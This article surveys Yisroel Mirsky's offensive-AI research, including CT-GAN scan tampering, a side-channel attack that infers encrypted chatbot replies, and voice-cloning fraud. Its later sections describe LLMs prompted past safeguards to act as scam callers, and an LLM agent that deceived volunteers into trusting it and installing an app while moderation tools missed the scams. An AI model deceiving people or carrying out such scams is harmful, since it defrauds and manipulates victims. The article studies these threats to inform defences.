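# Yisroel Mirsky's Public Warnings about AI-Enabled Cyberattacks and Deepfake Fraud

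## Mirsky's work and what he means by offensive AI

Yisroel Mirsky is a computer security researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, where he heads the Offensive AI Research Lab. He studies how criminals and spies can use artificial intelligence against people and organisations, and how they can attack those organisations' AI systems. Since 2019 he has warned in press interviews, talks and papers that AI makes impersonation, tampering and automated attacks cheaper. Many of his warnings concern social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving up access, information or money.

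Mirsky's personal website lists a doctorate from Ben-Gurion in 2018 and two years as a postdoctoral fellow at the Georgia Institute of Technology, in the labs of the security researcher Wenke Lee. He worked there on detecting malware and software vulnerabilities, according to Zuckerman Scholars, the programme that helps fund his present lab. He founded the lab in 2020 and is now a tenured assistant professor. In 2025 he won a European Research Council grant for a project on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level ability across many fields. Ben-Gurion University's *Dr. Yisroel Mirsky awarded prestigious ERC grant to safeguard future AI systems* quotes him as saying the project aims to anticipate the risks of such systems before anyone builds them.

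He speaks to hackers as well as academics. He presented work at DEF CON, a large annual US hacker conference, on tampered medical scans in 2019 and on eavesdropping on AI assistants in 2024. He has also appeared at the industry conferences Black Hat Asia and RSA, and at seminars at MIT and Royal Holloway. His most recent general statement is a talk, *Offensive AI Is Here. Now What?*, which he gave at Stanford in February 2026 and in Berlin that April.

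His subjects have their own vocabulary. A deepfake is believable audio, video or imagery that a neural network has made or altered. Voice cloning means copying a person's voice from a recorded sample, which lets an impostor make it say anything. A real-time deepfake is generated fast enough for a live call. Passive detection means searching the sound or picture of a suspicious call for flaws without interacting with the caller. The alternative, challenge-response, means asking the caller to do something that is easy for a genuine person but hard for an impostor's system.

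Mirsky's newer work focuses on large language models (LLMs), the AI models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, which learn from text to produce and interpret language. An LLM writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps. The 2024 DEF CON talk was about a side channel, which is information that leaks through how a system behaves, such as the size of its messages, rather than through the protected content. Topics in the 2026 talk included romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster builds an emotional bond over weeks of chat and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

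### Attacks using AI and attacks against AI

"Offensive AI" is Mirsky's umbrella term for all of this. The Offensive AI Research Lab's *What is Offensive AI?* divides it into attacks using AI and attacks against AI. In *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues (2023) cover both in one definition: "The use or abuse of AI to accomplish a malicious task". The abstract of a seminar Mirsky gave in November 2025, Ben-Gurion University's *Offensive AI* (2025), still pairs use and abuse.

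A fraudster who clones a finance director's voice and phones a clerk to ask for a transfer is using his own AI, and the call works just as well if the company has none. An intruder who changes a few pixels in an image so that a face-recognition system fails to identify him is exploiting a weakness in the company's model, and the trick would not work if a human guard replaced the system. A rough test is therefore whether the attack would still work if the victim had no AI. If it would not, it belongs to the branch that researchers call adversarial machine learning.

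The distinction is less clear when an attacker uses a cloned voice to fool a voice-authentication system, because the attacker is using one model to defeat another. Mirsky and his co-authors classify that case as "biometric spoofing". Such a broad definition suits a research lab, but it would make incidents hard to count.

The word "malicious" also matters because the same tool can be used for defense or attack. Engineers can use software that finds vulnerabilities to patch them, but attackers can use it to exploit them. Similarly, a disloyal employee could use a model trained to spot disloyal employees to learn how to look normal. Mirsky and his colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that researchers spell out the offensive implications even of defensive work.

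### Why an attacker would bother: coverage, speed and success

*The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues, 2021), the survey just quoted, is still the fullest statement of the general argument. It first appeared in June 2021, well over a year before ChatGPT, and is best read as history. Mirsky and his colleagues grant that attackers can manage some of these attacks without AI, but argue that AI changes the effort involved. They give three motives for adopting it: coverage, speed and success.

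An example with invented numbers helps distinguish the motives. Suppose a fraudster pays a helper $30 an hour to write phishing emails, which trick recipients into handing over passwords or money. The helper spends half an hour writing each email to suit its target, so labour costs $15 per target.

Coverage means reaching more targets with fewer people. If a language model drafts the emails and the helper spends one minute checking each, the labour cost falls to 50 cents per target. A $3,000 budget would then pay for 6,000 targets instead of 200.

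Speed matters partly because an intruder who finishes sooner gives defenders less time to notice. Speed also spreads fixed costs over more targets. Suppose the fraudster pays $240 for a look-alike website, and security firms block it after one eight-hour day. Working by hand, the helper sends 16 emails before the block, so the website adds $15 to the cost of each. With the model, 480 emails go out, and the website adds 50 cents to each. The full cost per target is now $30 by hand and $1 with AI.

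Success is the chance that an attempt works, which an attacker can raise with a better disguise or a better choice of target. If one target in a hundred falls for the email, each victim costs the fraudster $3,000 by hand and $100 with AI. If a more convincing email fools three in a hundred at the same $1 per target, the cost per victim drops to about $33.

Even if the public grew wary and only one AI-written email in a thousand succeeded, each victim would cost the attacker $1,000, a third of the cost by hand. Mirsky and his co-authors argue similarly that if 99% of mass phishing attempts fail, some still get through. Their expert panel rated mass phishing a large threat, even though it also thought such campaigns relatively easy to defeat. Mirsky and his co-authors also predicted that attackers might switch from a few slow, covert campaigns to many fast ones and overwhelm the people who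 have to respond.

### How 35 experts ranked the threats

The survey has two parts, a literature review and a poll. For the review, five academic workgroups divided up the MITRE ATT&CK matrix, a standard catalogue of the steps in a cyberattack from reconnaissance to final damage. Each group looked for ways in which AI could help with its own steps, and the groups then checked one another's work. From 225 papers they drew 33 offensive capabilities in the 2021 version and 32 in the final one, in seven groups:

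- automation, such as phishing campaigns that run themselves
- campaign resilience, such as disguising what a piece of malware does
- credential theft, such as working out keystrokes from their sound
- exploit development, such as finding flaws in software
- information gathering, such as mining public sources about a company
- social engineering, such as impersonation and fake online personas
- stealth, such as shaping network traffic so that it passes for normal

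Mirsky and colleagues' poll was small. It had 22 respondents in 2021, half of them academics, and 35 in the final version, 16 from academia and 19 from industry and government. All 35 had at least two years' experience in both AI and cybersecurity, and they answered 204 questions on an online form.

For each capability the experts gave four scores from 1 to 7, which the authors rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Profit (P) is what the attacker gains over methods without AI. Achievability (A) is how easily the attacker can build and deploy the tool, defeatability (D) is how easily the defender can detect or stop it, and harm (H) is the damage. The threat score is

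T = H × ½(P + A) / D

and anything above 1 counts as a significant threat. With P at 0.8, A at 0.7, H at 0.8 and D at 0.4, for example, T comes to 1.5. Double the defeatability to 0.8 and T falls to 0.75, below the line.

By this measure 19 of the 32 capabilities were significant threats. The 2021 text is less tidy. It gives 24 of 33 in one place and 23, or 72%, in another, a percentage that fits a total of 32. The highest-ranked capabilities also moved between versions:

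| Rank | Industry, 2021 | Academia, 2021 | Industry, 2023 | Academia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse engineering | Biometric spoofing | Impersonation | Impersonation |
| 2 | Impersonation | Impersonation | Spear phishing | Biometric spoofing |
| 3 | AI model theft | Spear phishing | Phishing campaigns | Target selection |
| 4 | Spear phishing | AI model theft | Persona building | Spear phishing |
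| 5 | Persona building | Mining public sources | Vulnerability detection | Mining public sources |

In industry's ranking, reverse engineering (recovering a program's workings from its compiled code) fell from first to sixth after the panel grew, and AI model theft fell from third to outside the top ten. Impersonation and spear phishing (phishing tailored to one victim) stayed in the top four of every list, so their high ranking is the most reliable result.

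Impersonation ranked first because the experts scored it high on all four measures, judging it easy to achieve, profitable, hard to prevent and very harmful. Mirsky and his co-authors explain that the weak point lies outside the defender's control. An attacker can prepare a cloned voice from a few seconds of audio without touching the company's network, and a person under pressure on the phone may accept a voice with audible flaws. Academics ranked biometric spoofing second, but industry experts left it out of their top ten. The researchers suggest this may be because few companies rely on biometric security.

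The exact scores are open to doubt for several reasons. The formula divides one set of opinions by another, so the threshold of 1 is meaningful only if a point of motivation is equivalent to a point of defeatability. Before rating anything, the participants also received an explanation of how offensive AI threatens organisations, which may have raised their scores. Several participants came from institutions where the authors work, including Microsoft, Purdue, Georgia Tech and the University of Cagliari. The 2021 version gave a margin of error of about 20%, which assumes a random sample. The final version omits that figure and cites the diversity of the panel instead.

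In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito treat the survey as a record of the field before LLMs and conclude that its predictions about social engineering, exploit development and information gathering came true. They also cite academic prototypes that now cover later stages of an attack, which the survey had judged AI too immature to carry out without human supervision.

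Newer polls cover what has happened to organisations, which is more useful than what experts fear. Gartner (2025), a business research firm, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025 and found that 62% of organisations had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months, either through social engineering or against an automated process. For attacks on AI applications through their prompts, the figure was 32%. Both branches of Mirsky's definition are therefore now ordinary business experience, the first about twice as common as the second. But the figures include only attacks that security leaders recognised and chose to report, and an organisation that dismissed one clumsy fake call counts the same as one that lost millions.

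### Where his own views are on record

There are few long interviews with Mirsky. Most press articles quote a sentence or two from him alongside comments from other people, and the coverage focuses on single demonstrations. The Offensive AI Research Lab's *Publications* page groups its press cuttings by demonstration, covering medical scans, voice deepfakes, AI assistants, fake calls, and projected "phantom" images that fool driver-assistance systems. A journalist writing about one of these has little reason to ask him about the whole field. His talk abstracts are broader and appear under his name alone, but they are only a few paragraphs long and don't include the evidence he presents in the talks.

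The papers contain the evidence, but they don't present Mirsky's views alone. The final version of the 2021 survey has eleven authors, and its rankings reflect the panel's judgments. A sentence from it is weak proof of what Mirsky himself believes, unless he has repeated the point elsewhere.

Second-hand accounts need the most care. Security Boulevard's *Using AI as an offensive cyber weapon* (2022), a post syndicated from the antivirus company Avast's blog, describes a visit to the lab and a real-time voice-cloning tool that gave the visitor "chills". The post is useful eyewitness evidence that the tool existed, but it doesn't quote Mirsky directly, and the conclusion that social engineering can now happen to anyone, however vigilant, is the visitor's. VentureBeat, reporting on the 2021 survey, wrote that "organizations told the researchers" which threats worried them most, but the respondents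 were 22 individuals giving personal opinions, and the paper states that these were not the views of their employers.

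## Warnings about trusted systems: medical scans and AI assistants

In his two most widely reported demonstrations, Mirsky attacked things that people rely on without checking. In 2019 he and three colleagues altered CT scans so that radiologists diagnosed nonexistent cancers and missed real ones. In 2024 he and three others guessed the content of ChatGPT's replies by watching encrypted traffic. The first attack threatens the integrity of data (the assurance that nobody has changed it), and the second threatens its confidentiality (the assurance that no outsider can read it).

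### How CT-GAN alters a scan

A CT scanner takes hundreds of X-ray cross-sections that together form a 3D picture of the body. Hospitals store these scans on an internal network called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where radiologists retrieve them. Anyone who alters a scan before the radiologist opens it can change the diagnosis.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) built software that makes such changes automatically. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One generates images while the other learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more realistic images. CT-GAN uses this for in-painting, filling a hole in a picture to match its surroundings. The software takes a small cube of the scan, blanks out the middle, fills the gap with the generator's output, and puts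 the cube back.

The training examples determine what fills the gap. The researchers trained one generator only on lung nodules at least 10 mm across, so it fills any gap with a large growth. They trained a second on tiny benign nodules, so it replaces a tumour with healthy-looking tissue.

The fakes are convincing because they match their surroundings. For comparison, the researchers pasted images of real tumours into ten healthy scans. A radiologist caught all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways, and their grain differed from the rest of the picture. To make the convincing fakes, the researchers needed only a free collection of 888 scans and 26 hours of training per network on a single graphics card.

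### What three radiologists missed

The researchers hired three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, and asked them to read 80 lung scans without telling them why. CT-GAN had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30, and the other 20 were genuine. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and declared 94% of those with removed tumours healthy. They made only one mistake in 60 readings of the genuine scans, so carelessness does not explain the result. They thought all the added tumours needed follow-up and a third needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

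Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The added tumours still fooled them 60% of the time and the removals 87%.

Kim Zetter reported in an April 2019 Washington Post story, reprinted in Ben-Gurion University's *Hospital viruses*, that the blind test used 70 altered scans, but that total covers both rounds, 60 in the first and 10 in the second. The 94% figure looks slightly high, because in the paper's patient-by-patient results, removals fooled the radiologists in 81 of 90 readings, or 90%.

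Three readers are enough to show that the attack works, because people who read genuine scans almost perfectly wouldn't misread nearly every altered one by chance. Mirsky and his co-authors argued that more readers would probably not change the results, because these three agreed so closely. That is reasonable for the blind round but not for the second, in which each radiologist saw only five scans with added tumours. The 60% is therefore 9 readings out of 15. Even if those readings were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%. One of the three had also noticed a pattern that gave away several fakes, and in a different group of three, everyone or no one might have noticed it.

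In a larger study, Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and his colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), only 41% noticed the AI images when they did not know the study's purpose. Once warned, they averaged 75% accuracy, and individual scores on the ChatGPT-made images ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference to their accuracy.

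ChatGPT produced many of Tordjman's fakes, so forgers no longer need to train their own networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, ran a similar blinded test with newer image models from OpenAI and Google. The fake images in both studies are flat pictures generated from scratch, whereas CT-GAN changes a small part of a real patient's 3D scan and leaves the rest of the body recognisable. Tordjman described synthetic CT and MRI images as the logical next step, which Mirsky's team had taken seven years earlier for local alterations.

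In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025), a detection program was better than a radiologist at telling synthetic images, including CT images, from real ones. It scored 89.8 and 90.1 on two measures, against the radiologist's 72.3 and 78.7. Mirsky has worked on detection too, co-writing a medical deepfake detector called Back-in-Time Diffusion. *HexMIL* (2026), a newer detector for manipulated CT scans, cites it alongside CT-GAN.

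Even 90% accuracy would be far too low for routine screening. If one scan in 10,000 were fake, such a detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every fake. Hospitals would do better to prevent tampering, or to make it obvious without anyone having to judge the image.

### Inside the hospital network

Mirsky tested how hard it would be to reach the scans at a hospital in Israel. The management had given permission, but the staff did not know when or how he would come. According to the Washington Post story, he walked into the radiology department after hours and connected a device to the network in 30 seconds, and nobody questioned him. The researchers then scanned a medical dummy to confirm they could intercept and manipulate the images. Within ten minutes they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members, which the hospital's systems were sending unencrypted.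 The hospital had tried to encrypt its scans but had configured the encryption incorrectly, so the images were sent in readable form.

Mirsky explained that hospitals are "very, very careful about privacy" when they share data with outsiders, because strict rules apply, but "tend to be pretty lenient" about what happens inside their own systems. He attributed this to other priorities, not indifference. Fotios Chantzis, a security engineer at the Mayo Clinic who took no part in the study, similarly told Zetter that many hospitals still assume outsiders cannot reach the internal network. A PACS software company with more than 2,000 installations told the researchers that its customers leave encryption off because "it is not common practice".

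In the best-known scenario, which Mirsky and his colleagues described to the Post, attackers could plant a cancer in a presidential candidate's scan so that the candidate leaves the race to seek treatment. The paper also describes insurance fraud, in which a claimant adds a small brain haemorrhage or spinal fracture to his own scan, and a form of ransom, in which criminals alter a few scans and demand payment from the hospital to reveal which ones.

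Insurance fraud seems the most practical of these, because the "patient" takes part in the fraud and can choose a small clinic with weak security. A candidate would presumably ask for a second scan elsewhere. Christian Dameff, an emergency physician and security researcher at the University of California, San Diego, told the Post that doctors take several steps before they operate or prescribe chemotherapy, though the patient would still suffer distress and insurance trouble. The researchers in effect reply that frightening the patient is enough for many purposes. Dameff's safeguards also do little for a patient whose tumour has been removed from the scan, since a clean result gives doctors less reason to order another test. Radiologists who knew about the attack found removed tumours harder to detect than added ones.

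Mirsky advised hospitals to encrypt the whole imaging network and digitally sign every scan. Encryption keeps an intruder from reading or usefully changing a scan as it crosses the network, but it doesn't stop someone from altering the file later on the server. A digital signature reveals changes made in either place. The scanner uses a secret key to compute a code from the image, and if anyone changes the image afterwards, the code no longer matches. Mirsky added that radiologists' workstations must check the signatures and flag any scan that fails. An attacker who controls the scanner's own computer could still alter the image before it is signed.

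The standard file format for medical scans can already hold signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use them. Old equipment is one reason. Suzanne Schwartz of the US Food and Drug Administration told the Post that many hospitals lack the money for more secure equipment or run 20-year-old infrastructure that cannot support newer technology. In 2026 Tordjman's team was still recommending that scans be signed when they are captured, along with the use of invisible watermarks.

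### How an encrypted reply gives away its words

The attack on AI assistants exploited streaming, which sends a reply piece by piece so that the user can watch it appear. In early 2024 most assistants sent each token as soon as the model produced it. The attack did not break the encryption, which hides a message's characters but adds only a fixed amount to its length. An eavesdropper can subtract that amount to learn how many characters each token has.

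Suppose an assistant replies "You should see a doctor." Tokens usually include the space before a word, so their lengths are 3, 7, 4, 2, 7 and 1. With 90 bytes of overhead per message, an eavesdropper would see 93, 97, 94, 92, 97 and 91 bytes. The final 1 is almost certainly a punctuation mark, but "You should see a lawyer." would produce the same numbers.

The ambiguity grows quickly. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence with two blanks, one for a four-letter noun and one for a five-letter noun, which can be filled in nearly 800,000 ways in English. The team, which included Mirsky, therefore trained a language model to translate lengths into text.

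Two regularities help the model guess sentences. People tend to stay on one subject, so the researchers gave the model each guessed sentence as context for the next. If the previous sentence was about a rash, for example, "doctor" is a better guess than "lawyer". Assistants also reuse stock openings, such as saying that they are an AI language model or have no personal beliefs, and anyone can collect samples of their style. Training on that style matters a great deal, because the model's success rate on opening sentences fell from 53% to 5% when the researchers trained it on ordinary web text instead of ChatGPT's replies.

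### What the success rates measured

The press reported that the attack could reconstruct 29% of responses and infer the topic of 55%. Those figures come from the March 2024 preprint of *What Was Your Prompt?* and describe only the first segment of a reply, roughly its opening sentence. The figures for first segments are slightly lower in the final version, for which the researchers removed test questions that closely resembled training questions.

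| Share of 10,000 GPT-4 replies | Preprint, March 2024 | Final paper, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening: topic inferred | 54.5% | 52.8% |
| Opening: reconstructed | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| Opening: correct to the character | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Whole reply: topic inferred | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Whole reply: reconstructed | 5.5% | 8.8% |
| Whole reply: correct to the character | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Both headline terms are defined by cosine similarity, a score from −1 to 1 for how close two texts are in meaning. "Reconstructed" means a score above 0.9, and "topic inferred" means a score above 0.5. The lower threshold is generous, since the model turned a sentence about alcohol harming the liver into one about alcohol harming sleep, and this counted as a success with a score of 0.66. In the final version, Weiss and colleagues justified the threshold with a survey of 100 people, most of whom thought that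 guesses scoring above about 0.5 gave away the content or topic.

On subjects outside the training material, success at identifying the topic fell to 28%. On live traffic, it ranged from 30% to 53% for OpenAI's browser services and Microsoft's Copilot. It was about 18% for OpenAI's developer interface, which sent tokens in pairs.

Mirsky put it much more bluntly. "Currently, anybody can read private chats sent from ChatGPT and other services," he told Ars Technica, as TechRadar's *More security flaws found in popular AI chatbots* reports. In the next sentence he narrowed "anybody" to "anyone who can observe the traffic", such as someone on the same café Wi-Fi or a malicious actor elsewhere on the internet. That qualification is fair, but "read" is still too strong. For most replies the eavesdropper gets a rough idea of the subject or a wrong guess, and cannot tell which. Cloudflare's *Mitigating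 a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* explains that the attacker has no original to compare the guess with. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models.

Kaspersky's *How hackers can read your chats with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot* adds that the method would probably not recover names, numbers or addresses reliably. The security firm also expects the method to work worse outside English, where tokens are shorter, but gives no test results. Still, exposing just the subject of a chat can be damaging if it is an illness or a divorce.

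The word "currently" was probably out of date as well. The researchers began warning vendors on 1 February 2024, and by their account most had fixed the problem within a month, before the story came out on 14 March. Perplexity, WriteSonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not answered after six weeks of messages. Mirsky gave his DEF CON talk later that year.

### Padding, grouping and the leaks that remained

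The researchers suggested that vendors add random padding to each message, send tokens in larger groups, or hold back the reply until it is complete. Padding uses more bandwidth, and the other two options make the assistant feel slower. OpenAI and Cloudflare chose padding. Cloudflare attached a string of random length to every message and extended the protection to customers who reach other companies' models through its gateway. Cloudflare had seen no malicious use of the attack.

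Google's Gemini had escaped the earlier attack because it did not send its replies token by token, but this protection turned out to be only partial. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried a less ambitious attack on 28 models. They trained classifiers to recognise, from the size and timing of encrypted packets, whether a user had asked about one chosen subject, the legality of money laundering. They did not try to recover the text. They used 100 phrasings of that question and 11,716 unrelated questions.

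The best classifier for each of a dozen models scored above 98% on a measure of how well it caught the target conversations without raising false alarms. The score for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time, was 84%, well above chance. A classifier using only packet sizes scored 98.6% on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had introduced padding the year before, so its first fix apparently did not cover the developer interface that McDonald and Bar Or tested.

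McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target subject, an eavesdropper could find at least a fifth of such conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. Their data cannot rule out false alarms, however. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had passed without one, the true rate could still be about 1 in 4,000, which would mean two or three false alarms for each target conversation. They recommend a conservative reading. But a shortlist of three or four people out of 10,000 would still be useful to a government looking for dissidents.

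After McDonald and Bar Or alerted vendors in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined or never replied. Padding lowered the classifier's score on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini only from 97.5% to 92.9%, probably because it hides packet sizes but not timing. Microsoft nevertheless no longer considers the attack a practical risk. It advises worried users to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN or turn streaming off.

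Response timing can also leak information from the vendor's servers. To save work, the servers store calculations for prompts that begin the same way, so an unusually fast first token can reveal that another user recently sent the same opening. The defence in *Mirage*, published in November 2026, delays the whole reply to a suspected attacker so that a stored opening looks like a new one. Delaying only the first token would be unsafe because the server keeps generating during the delay.

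## Why AI makes impersonation and scams cheaper

Mirsky warns that a criminal can copy a face or voice from very little material, using software that runs on an ordinary computer and takes little skill. He says victims trust a voice because they know it, and that language models can now hold the conversations, so a gang no longer needs a worker for each one. He made the points about faces and voices in a 2023 interview with the Los Angeles Times, and the point about conversation in papers and comments from 2024 onwards.

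### How little a forger needs

In the interview, Mirsky said that one photo was enough to fake a face, that three or four seconds of audio were enough to fake a voice, and that a gaming computer could run the software. The same article included a reply that the tools then widely available needed far more material.

Both statements were probably true, because Mirsky was describing what laboratories could do. A visitor who tried his lab's voice cloner in 2022 recalled that it needed only a few seconds of speech, and Microsoft researchers had built VALL-E, a program that worked from a three-second sample. Frankovits and Mirsky (2023) wrote in *The Threat of Real Time Deepfakes* that attackers could already generate deepfakes in real time. But most fraudsters depend on tools they can download or buy.

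That has improved since. According to Ynetnews' *Deepfake video scams emerge as a major cyber threat in Israel*, Israel's National Cyber Directorate warns that criminals use readily available software to impersonate chief executives, doctors and lawyers, sometimes live. The directorate received 250 reports of deepfake videos in a year, though most of the videos imitated public figures. Evidence also comes from the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates house and control their workers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and at least three quarters described fake faces or voices as part of the work, for example in short "verification" video calls.

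It is less clear how many seconds of audio the criminals' tools need. The number hardly matters for many targets, such as company directors and podcasters, who have hours of speech online. The three-second figure matters more for private people, whose only public recordings may be a few short clips.

These scams still require skilled work, but it only has to be done once for hundreds of operators. Scam compounds train newcomers who have no experience, and they also employ software teams, including AI specialists, to build the deepfake and translation tools.

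### Familiarity and authenticity

In the interview, Mirsky gave the example of a parent who hears a clone of their son's voice begging for money. People "confuse familiarity with authenticity", he said. A voice is familiar if it matches the listener's memory of someone, and authentic if that person is really speaking. Because good mimics are rare, a familiar voice used to be decent evidence that the person was really speaking, but cloning makes a familiar voice easy to fake.

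Mirsky added that companies train their staff to be suspicious of strangers but not of a colleague's voice. According to Ynetnews, a finance officer at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call in early 2024 on which every other participant was a deepfake. They appeared to be the chief financial officer and several executives he knew well, and they asked for urgent transfers for a secret acquisition. He made 15 transfers totaling $25 million. Checking that the callers looked and sounded right would not have protected him.

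A 2024 attack on the Israeli cybersecurity company Wiz is a harder case, because familiarity worked as a defence. Employees received a call in what seemed to be their chief executive's voice, and enough of them noticed that it sounded slightly wrong. The forgers had cloned his voice from a conference talk. He is uncomfortable in front of an audience, so the clone sounded more strained than the voice his staff hear every day. But the staff had checked only whether the voice sounded familiar, which worked because the forgers chose a poor sample. A clone made from a recording of an ordinary meeting might have fooled them.

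Fraudsters can also build familiarity with someone they have never met. The victim of a romance-baiting scam has never met the person in the chat, but after weeks of daily messages that person feels like a friend. Because the scammer isn't impersonating someone the victim knows, the victim can't check by calling the real person.

### Letting a model do the talking

Even with a cloned voice, someone has to decide what to say, and a human caller can manage only one call at a time. In *Exploiting LLMs for Scam Automation*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and Mirsky (2024) examined how to replace the caller. Speech recognition turns the victim's words into text, a language model writes the answer, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. They found that, despite safeguards, publicly available models could be made to imitate authorities and ask for personal financial information. They treated the use of cloned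 voices in "virtual kidnapping", where the caller pretends to be holding a relative, as a future threat.

This five-page discussion paper for a workshop on deepfakes was mainly about whether models would take on the role, not how many people would believe them. Mirsky sounded more certain later that year, when he wrote to a journalist that attackers could now craft "sophisticated, personalized scams with minimal human oversight".

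Other researchers soon supported his claims about feasibility and price. *AI Model Successfully Used to Power Automated Scam Agents* (Stahie, 2024) describes how a team at the University of Illinois built scam callers on OpenAI's voice mode for less than a dollar. Those phone scams end after one call, but a romance-baiting scam takes weeks or months, and the model has to retain details from earlier conversations.

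### What insiders told the researchers

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* is about this longer kind of fraud. Mirsky is listed last among its seven authors. Gressel and colleagues released the preprint in December 2025 and published the final version at USENIX Security, a major academic conference, in August 2026.

Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, which is almost the only way to reach them but does not produce a random sample.

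Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into three stages. In the "hook", workers message strangers, pretending to have the wrong number, or approach people on dating sites, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the "line", they chat with the remaining targets every day until they win their trust. In the "sinker", senior staff take over, coax the victim onto a fake cryptocurrency platform, show early profits, and demand ever larger deposits.

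The hook and line stages took up 87% of the workforce in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, whose structure the researchers pieced together from survivors' floor plans and staffing data. About 260 people chatted with targets, while 40 managed, closed the frauds, laundered money and ran the technology. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general. One division is limited evidence for that, though insiders from other compounds described the same split between junior chatters and senior closers.

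The chatting is repetitive, with workers following playbooks and often copying and pasting, so the researchers think a model could do it. All 34 insiders they asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day to polish their tone, translate messages and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% knew of trials that went further, such as one operator using a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

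### A week of texting with a machine

To test whether a model could handle that stage alone, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an LLM agent, which ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The volunteers thought both were human.

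Each morning the agent loaded a plan for the day, summaries of earlier days and the latest messages. It waited a few minutes before replying, split long answers into short texts, made typing errors, and messaged again after a silence unless the volunteer had signed off. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the apology.

On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The results for the 22 people who finished were as follows:

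| Measure | LLM agent | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.31 |
| Installed the app | 46% | 18% |

The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). It was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The agent also scored higher on reliability and trust in an online setting, but those differences could be due to chance.

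The app result is weaker. The percentages represent ten people and four people, and their strength as evidence depends on how many people complied with both the agent and the human. Chance would produce a result this lopsided about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the human also complied with the agent, and about 18% of the time if nobody complied with both. The requests also differed. Greenberg (2026) explains in *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* that the human recommended a game, while the agent asked for help trying out a program it claimed to have written. People may be more willing to do a friend a favour than to take up a recommendation. The researchers used different apps so that the volunteers would not notice the same request twice.

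Mirsky told Greenberg of WIRED that the agent can "outperform a human at building this exploitable emotional trust". This was true of the humans in the study. Greenberg's article says the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, the human partners were recruits from the first author's university who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their regular jobs. Gressel and colleagues concede that a professional would probably do better, and nobody has tested the agent against someone with months of practice and a quota to meet.

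Only one volunteer realized without being told that a partner was a chatbot. Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one, compared with the 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also suggests that the clues were there all week but people had no reason to look for them, and Mirsky had said much the same about familiar voices.

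### What the safeguards caught

The researchers also tested whether AI companies' moderation tools would detect such a scam. Because they could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside firms, they had a model write 250 week-long dialogues covering the hook and the line. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, and the tools from Meta and Google flagged 2% or less. When the researchers read the flagged messages, they found that every one had been flagged for a reason other than the scam. In one case, OpenAI's tool had classified a teasing compliment as harassment. Help Net Security's *LLMs are automating the human part of romance scams* (2025) gives the detection rate as 0% to 18.8%, where 18.8% is the share of dialogues OpenAI's tool flagged for any reason and 0% is the share that any tool identified as scams.

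The false alarms might still be useful, since OpenAI's tool flagged 47 scam dialogues and only one of 250 ordinary chats. But a dialogue counted as flagged if even one message was, and each scam dialogue ran to more than 200 messages, so the gap may partly reflect length. Meta's tool did much better where the fraud was explicit, flagging 98% of dialogues in which a fake tax official made threats. A romance-baiting chat contains nothing that explicit until the money stage, and by then a human has taken over.

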